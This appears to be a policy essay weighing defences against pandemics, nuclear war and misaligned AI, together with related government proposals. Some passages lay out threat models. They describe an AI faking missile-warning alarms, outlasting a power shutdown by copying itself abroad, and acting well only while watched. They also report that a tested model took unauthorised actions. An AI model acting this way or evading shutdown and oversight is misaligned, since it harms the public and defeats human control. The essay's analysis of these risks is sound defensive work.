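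Patel and colleagues recommend enough equipment to clean the air in every vital workplace as effectively as replacing it 2.5 times an hour. In a room where the air mixes evenly, this removes about 92 per cent of the particles initially present within an hour, although an infected person keeps adding more.

*The four pillars* favours reusable rubber-like respirators for protective equipment. They typically filter out at least 99 per cent of particles and can last more than ten years in storage. If they also filter exhaled air, transmission between two wearers falls by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. The benefit shrinks quickly if people take their masks off. Someone who is unmasked for a tenth of their exposure breathes in about a ninth of the dose they would get with no mask at all, rather than a hundredth.

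*Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the 540 million disposable masks in the American national stockpile in 2022 would have lasted the country's 50 million essential workers about ten days. *The four pillars* suggests buying 30 million reusable respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. The proposal itself gives a usual price of $20 to $80, so the plan depends on much cheaper masks. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5.

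rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* offers one reason for the neglect. The American programme that prepares for health emergencies has spent most of its budget on drugs and vaccines, usually developing one product for each disease, and is poorly equipped to buy lamps and filters.

Patel and colleagues concluded that physical defences against even severe pandemics are plausible. But they assumed a swift bureaucracy and wide public compliance to test the equipment separately from human behaviour. Neither assumption held everywhere during COVID-19.

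### Fast vaccines

Britain approved its first COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time to 100 days. Yet a disease whose cases doubled every three days without slowing would spread from one person to the whole world's population in 99 days. Even a 100-day vaccine would come too late unless other measures slowed the spread. If masks and clean air stretched the doubling time to twelve days, an alarm raised when 0.1 per cent of people were infected would come about four months before almost everyone was, leaving time to vaccinate many people before they caught the disease.

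Politics can also slow vaccines down. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, one of the quickest kinds to redesign for a new virus. Vaccines are a weaker defence against a misaligned AI than against a natural pandemic, since the AI could respond by releasing a different pathogen.

### Nuclear launch, alert levels and warning systems

A rule that only people may order a nuclear launch stops governments from handing the decision to a machine. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2023 American bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which did not become law. Neither the bill nor the 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents would have helped in the false-warning case.

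Lower alert levels would help in that case by giving leaders time. A government can, for example, store warheads away from their missiles so that a launch takes hours to prepare. Critics fear that in a crisis both sides would race to restore their readiness, and that the side that finished first might be tempted to strike. This is less of a worry for a country with missile submarines at sea, which are hard to find and could retaliate after an attack. Its leaders can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real. The United States and Russia still keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes, however.

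Warning systems are more reliable if they combine different kinds of sensor, such as satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track missiles in flight. If each gave a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and the faults were independent, both would give one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But an AI with access to the network that combines their data could fake both alarms at once, so officers also need a way to check with the sensor stations without using the same software.

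Smaller arsenals would limit the damage from a nuclear war, no matter who started it, though only very deep cuts would prevent a famine. The trend is unfavourable. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### Food, power and the option of a shutdown

Backup generators, practice in restarting the grid and plans for producing food without sunlight or electricity all help people survive a disaster, whatever caused it. Preparing for blackouts would also make it easier for a government to cut the power to a runaway AI, an option that Denkenberger and colleagues mention. Leaders would hesitate to do this if a long blackout would kill many of their citizens, and an AI that understood this could ignore the threat.

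Preparing for blackouts reduces the harm from cutting power to a misaligned AI as a last resort, but the blackout might still fail to stop it. Large data centres have their own batteries and generators, and the AI might have copied itself to another country. The outage would also shut down computers and communications that defenders needed. Disconnecting individual data centres would do less damage, but officials would have to know in advance where the AI was running and have the legal authority to act.

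### Measures aimed at AI itself

Testing before deployment is meant to find dangerous abilities and signs that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Bernardi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the British government's testing institute had not received some leading models before their release, partly because companies found it difficult to deal with institutes in several countries. By 2026 the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and caught it taking unauthorised actions. But a deceptive system may behave well while developers are watching, and tests can themselves be dangerous, since the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere happened during them.

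Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a company first gives access to a few users and then gradually to more. This gives everyone else time to prepare and lets the company withdraw a system before it is widely used.

Incident reporting helps one developer learn from another's failures. Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Both companies chose to publish their incidents, but a less open company might not have. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

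Limits on AI development would have to be international to work for long. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the computing power used to train AI and track the specialised chips. Governments have not agreed to anything like this. A fixed limit would weaken over time, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to train AI. Bernardi and colleagues note that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well.

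| Measure | Nature and accidents | Human attackers | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | No effect | Stops some who need to buy DNA | Stops some attempts made through suppliers |
| Early detection, clean air, masks | Strong | Strong | Strong for pandemics, but it may use another route |
| Fast vaccines | Strong if other measures buy time | Moderate | Weaker, since it may release something else |
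| Lower alert levels, independent sensors | Strong for false alarms | Some help against faked warnings | Strong for false warnings, unless it controls every channel |
| Food and power backups | Strong | Strong | Moderate, and they make a shutdown less costly |
| AI testing and limits on development | Almost none | Some, by limiting the tools available | Strong if they work |

### Access to AI helps attackers as well as defenders

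Defenders need capable AI, but wider access also gives it to more attackers. The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying or restricting broad access to abilities that favour attackers, and strengthening the use of AI for defence. Abilities that help attackers are hard to separate from those that help defenders. Bernardi and colleagues observe that removing knowledge of viruses from a model would hinder terrorists, but also students and scientists who fight disease.

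One compromise is to limit who can use a model instead of what it can do, as Anthropic did when it gave selected organisations early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Someone then has to decide who counts as a defender. Large software companies are easy to identify and likely to be included, while a small hospital or a volunteer programmer may have to wait. The arrangement also gives AI companies more power over everyone else's security, which is a problem for anyone who fears that too few people will control advanced AI.

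Secrecy creates a similar problem. Monrad and colleagues want to keep attackers from learning which DNA suppliers might let a dangerous order through. But that secrecy also makes it hard for honest customers and legislators to find out which suppliers are careless, so those companies face less public pressure to improve.

### Surveillance that others could capture

Under the new American policy, suppliers must keep their screening records for at least eight years, and reports of suspicious orders go to authorities such as the FBI. Investigators could use these records to trace an attack, but an intruder could use them to find people and laboratories that handle dangerous material. Buterin's warning that an AI could take over a central surveillance system applies here, although a list of DNA orders is far less intrusive than the cameras Bostrom imagined.

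Some forms of monitoring reveal less about individuals than others. Airport wastewater mixes material from thousands of people, so health officials can learn that a new virus has arrived without learning who brought it. Keeping records in separate places and deleting those nobody needs would also limit what an intruder could steal, though it would make investigators' work somewhat harder.

### When confidence in defences weakens caution

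The moral hazard that can weaken food plans also applies to AI. Defences that halve the harm from each attack do not reduce total harm if they also double the number of attacks. The Federation of American Scientists recommends resilience but adds that it "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

In their framework, Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a system with some hacking ability might deserve less attention in a country with strong cyber defences. This works if the developer can keep the system inside that country. Once people can download it, attackers can also use it against the countries with the weakest defences.

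*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for resilience on competitive grounds. Jackson, a RAND researcher, expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life. A country that reaches advanced AI later but handles accidents better could therefore gain more from it than the country that got there first. This gives governments a selfish reason to invest in resilience, which may persuade officials who do not worry about extinction. It could also persuade them to deploy AI faster, since a country that recovers well can withstand more accidents. That would be reasonable for the accidents Jackson mainly discusses, which cost millions or billions of dollars, but not for disasters from which recovery is impossible.

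Defences can also deter attackers, especially if investigators can identify who was responsible. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting the United States from biological threats by making it better at preventing, detecting, tracing and recovering from them. Deterrence may influence a state, and perhaps an AI with something to lose, but it has no effect on a natural virus and probably little on a group that wants to die.

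### Money and skilled people

Much of the work on both dangers falls to the same institutions. America's standards agency, NIST, must test the DNA-screening software, but the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". Monrad and colleagues write that nobody is in charge of several crucial parts of their strategy. A scientist who understands both AI and biology can test models for a developer or help design a detection system, but will struggle to do both well.

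Published comparisons of cost-effectiveness do not settle how to divide such people's time. But measures with everyday benefits have a practical advantage, because a government can justify them even if it doubts that a catastrophe is likely. Cleaner air also reduces colds and influenza, and repaired software also stops ordinary criminals. These measures are less likely than an unused stockpile to lose their funding after ten years without a catastrophe.

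### Whether to hurry or to wait

AI would probably make biological risks worse before it made them better. Some people want to build aligned superintelligence quickly because it could protect humanity from every other danger, above all engineered pandemics, perhaps by inventing treatments for any disease or stopping dangerous research. But nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, and faster progress in biology brings that knowledge closer. Even models that refused every dangerous request would speed up biology as a whole, and people could misuse the results without AI's help. If AI packed a century of research into ten years, governments would have only those ten years to respond.

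A superintelligence might later end the danger from biology by controlling what anyone can do in the field. People would then have given up much of their control over science, which is close to what those who fear disempowerment want to avoid. If people kept that control, some could still misuse biological knowledge.

Defences could improve as fast as the danger, so this argument doesn't prove that AI increases biological risk overall. But some defences depend more on construction and law than on research. Suppose, for illustration, that the knowledge needed for an extinction-level pathogen is 60 years away without AI and six years away with it, and that installing air-cleaning equipment and building up stockpiles would take 15 years from today. The defences would be ready long before the danger without AI, but nine years after it with AI. Slowing AI to half that speed would move the danger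 to year 12 and cut the exposure to three years.

The delay helps in this example only because people start building at once. If they waited until the danger arrived, they would be exposed for 15 years in every case, and slowing AI would only postpone the exposure.

Delay also has drawbacks, because nuclear war and natural pandemics would remain possible in the meantime and people would wait longer for new medicines. The forecasts of nuclear war quoted earlier imply a yearly chance of 0.05 to 0.25 per cent that more than 10 million people die in one. If an aligned superintelligence would have removed that danger completely, postponing it by ten years would add 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points of risk. Considering only this risk, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an equally bad AI catastrophe by more than that. This calculation favours hurrying, because it assumes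 that AI would end the threat of war at once. But if only careful developers delayed, careless ones might take the lead, and the delay could raise the risk from AI as well.

### What governments have proposed

Most recent proposals concern human access to dangerous biology. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk research. Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health as saying the policy treats some research as too risky to pursue and holds institutions accountable for reporting risks. British ministers are considering a DNA screening law that would make laboratories check their customers, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

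The European Commission proposed common screening rules in December 2025, including for benchtop machines. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, a law firm's summary, adds that an advisory group would watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, national rules differ or do not exist. Progress is slow. Health ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

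On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

| Proposal | Cause it mainly addresses | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
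| American DNA-screening policy | Human attackers' access to a route | In force by stages until October 2027 |
| American policy on high-risk research | Laboratory accidents and reckless research | Issued in July |
| British DNA-screening law | Human attackers and careless researchers | Under consideration |
| EU Biotech Act | Human misuse of biotechnology | Under negotiation |
| British call for human control of AI | Misaligned AI and excessive delegation | A call for agreement, with no binding rules |

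The four biological measures are more concrete than the British call, perhaps because governments already know how to regulate laboratories and suppliers. They would also make some attacks by a misaligned AI harder, but they would not stop anyone from building one. The Manchester Compact might, if it led to checks that could stop a deployment. A promise of human control without inspections would be easy to sign but hard to enforce, especially where competition rewards companies and armed forces for letting machines decide. None of the five measures would by itself install air filters in buildings or stockpile respirators.
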